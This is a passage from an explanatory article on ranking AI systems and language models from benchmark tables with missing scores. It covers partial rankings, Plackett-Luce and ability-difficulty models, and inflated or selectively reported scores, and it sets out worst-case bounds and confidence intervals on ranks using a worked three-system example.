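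The plain average ranks M7 first based on one score. M9 did worse than M2 and M3 on every task they share, but the plain average ranks it above both because it has no score on question answering, which is hard. The partial rankings correct both mistakes, but they put M5, which has no scores, sixth, ahead of four systems that have scores. A leaderboard using this method would need to require a minimum number of scores per system.

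The method has two versions for tables that give a score for every test item. The one-level version treats each item as a separate ranking and adds them up, so tasks with more items have more influence. The two-level version ranks the systems within each task and then combines those rankings, which gives every task equal weight.

Himmi and colleagues tested the task-level method on four benchmarks, including GLUE (105 systems and nine tasks) and GEM, which has gaps by design. For the item-level versions, they collected over 131 million scores from dialogue, image description, summarization, translation and generating text from data. They randomly removed a growing share of the scores and measured how well each method's ranking correlated with its own ranking on the full data. With 5% to 40% of the task scores missing, the correlation was generally more than ten points higher for the partial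 rankings than for plain averages. Both item-level versions were also more stable than averages. Every method's correlation fell to zero as the last scores were removed.

This shows that the method is stable, but comparing each method with its own earlier ranking doesn't show which one ranks the systems correctly. The choice matters a great deal, since the two methods agreed on the best system in only 10% to 52% of cases in the task-level experiments, depending on the benchmark. Some of the disagreement probably has nothing to do with gaps. GEM mixes measures such as text similarity and vocabulary size, and an average of those means little even in a complete table. Using ranks avoids that problem, but the problem doesn't arise in a table that reports balanced accuracy throughout.

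A related approach estimates a strength γ for each system, and assumes that system i beats system j with probability

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings of more than two systems. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, applied it to individual test items from four leaderboards. Its rankings correlated at 0.64 to 0.99 with the leaderboards' own rankings by average score, and remained close to them with 95% of the measurements missing. However, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found that the model did not beat plain averaging on complete data.

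The model can estimate strengths only if a chain of wins leads from every system to every other. The example fails this condition because B never loses, so the best estimate of its strength is infinite. Such a failure is unlikely with thousands of test items, but it could easily happen in a table with one score per dataset.

### Fitting ability and difficulty

Rankings ignore how large a win is. Another approach keeps the scores and estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each dataset together. The simplest version assumes that

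score = ability of the system + easiness of the dataset.

In the example, B is two points better than A on their shared datasets and four points better than C, while C is 1.7 points better than A. No set of abilities fits all three differences exactly. The least-squares fit puts C 1.5 points above A and B 3 points above A, with predicted averages of 75 for A, 76.5 for C and 78 for B. It predicts that B would score 74.3 and 63.8 on datasets 3 and 4, slightly above C's actual scores. These predictions assume that B's advantage on easy data carries over to hard data, which the table cannot confirm.

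Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a more flexible version on language models:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models with scores on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so we can compare two models even if they have no benchmarks in common.

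They fitted this to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. They left out models with three or fewer scores and then varied several of their choices:

- A looser limit on the number of scores produced similar abilities overall, but more models with implausibly high or low ones.
- Using a different benchmark to fix the scale made little difference.
- Dropping random sets of benchmarks 100 times gave estimates of yearly progress mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 for the full data.
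- Replacing the S-curve with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, fitted the data equally well.

These checks are reassuring about long-term trends, the study's main purpose, but less so about close rankings. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and neighbouring models can swap places without changing the estimate of yearly progress.

The model also assumes that one number describes a system's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required recognizing places in images. Verifiers' relative performance can also vary by dataset. In *TRUE*, the word-overlap baseline was poor on average but beat a much better verifier on one dataset, where a single ability score would have predicted the opposite.

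Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says covers 41 benchmarks. The index now gives each model a range that should contain its true ability with 90% probability, given the statistical model's assumptions. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes provide little information about ability. Under this rule, neither B nor C would have a rating.

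### Hidden failures and inflated scores

Suppose B's developers tested it on datasets 3 and 4, got 55 and 40, and left those scores out. B's true average would be 67.3, the lowest of the three. The published table would be the same, so five of the six methods would still put B first. Better statistics can't fix this, because the information is not in the table.

Readers can still work out how low B's missing scores would have to be to change the ranking. B falls behind A if it averages less than 63 on datasets 3 and 4, only two points below A's average there. B's lead therefore deserves suspicion if its developers had a reason to skip those datasets.

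Aggregation can't remove the effect of overlap with training data either. Suppose B scored 92 on dataset 1 but would have scored 86 if it hadn't trained on some of the items. With the score of 86, the ability model would put C first with 76 and B second with 75.3. The inflated score moves B to the top. It also makes dataset 1 look easier, which raises C's estimated lead over A from 1.0 to 1.5 points even though neither system's scores have changed.

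Some ranking methods limit how much a few inflated scores can change a model's rank. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a leaderboard with 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the median was 13 tasks when ranking by average score and 22 when ranking by average win rate, which is equivalent to the Borda count if there are no ties. The calculation assumes that the table is complete and that training on a task puts the model first on it. Ranking by win rate makes it harder to reach first place this way, but it doesn't identify or correct inflated scores.

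Ho and colleagues looked for inflated or selectively reported scores by estimating abilities separately from benchmarks that leading AI companies publicize and from other benchmarks. The estimates from publicized benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could be due to chance. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

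### When the ranking is undecided

Researchers can calculate the highest and lowest averages a system could have, rather than guess its missing scores. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) applies such worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed for missing data, to systems that rank items for users. The bounds require no assumption about why the data are missing. According to *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a missing score could take any value in its full range unless there is a reason to narrow it, and entering zero does not solve the problem.

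For a system with m of n scores missing, the range of possible averages has a width of

(m / n) · (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

In the example, A's average is exactly 75, B's could be anywhere from 43.5 to 93.5, and C's could be anywhere from 53.8 to 78.8. We therefore can't rank any two of the systems by their full averages from the table alone.

A modest assumption narrows the ranges. No score in the table differs from A's score on the same dataset by more than four points. If that is also true of the missing scores, the possible averages are:

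| System | Lowest average | Highest average | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2–3 |
| B | 74.0 | 78.0 | 1–3 |
| C | 75.3 | 77.3 | 1–2 |

C now beats A whatever the missing scores are, which contradicts the results of the two most common methods, averaging the available scores and keeping only shared datasets. Nearly all the methods rank B first, but that place remains undecided. The next step is to run B on datasets 3 and 4, which would narrow the widest range. If the developers hid poor results, however, the four-point assumption may be false, and only the full range is safe to use.

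Even in a complete table, scores are uncertain because each comes from a limited number of test items. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) converts confidence intervals for scores into a range of possible ranks. A system's best possible rank is found by counting as better only the rivals whose whole interval lies above the system's interval, and its worst by counting every rival whose interval reaches above the bottom of the system's interval. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gets similar ranges by testing each pair of models.

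Himmi and colleagues give a confidence interval for the share of comparisons that one system wins against another. After z comparisons, the interval extends on each side by

√(−ln δ / (2z))

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 1%, a system that has won every comparison so far needs at least ten of them before the interval excludes an even match. On the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact, one verifier would have to beat another on every dataset. The formula is cautious, and using individual test items provides many more comparisons, but the result then applies only to new items from the same datasets.

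Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined a complete table of results for 395 models on 28,659 test items from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They tested whether the higher-ranked model was better in each of the 394 pairs of adjacent models, and only three differences were larger than chance could easily explain. One of those three, involving the third-ranked model, could no longer be distinguished from chance if the developer had privately tried three or more versions and submitted the best.
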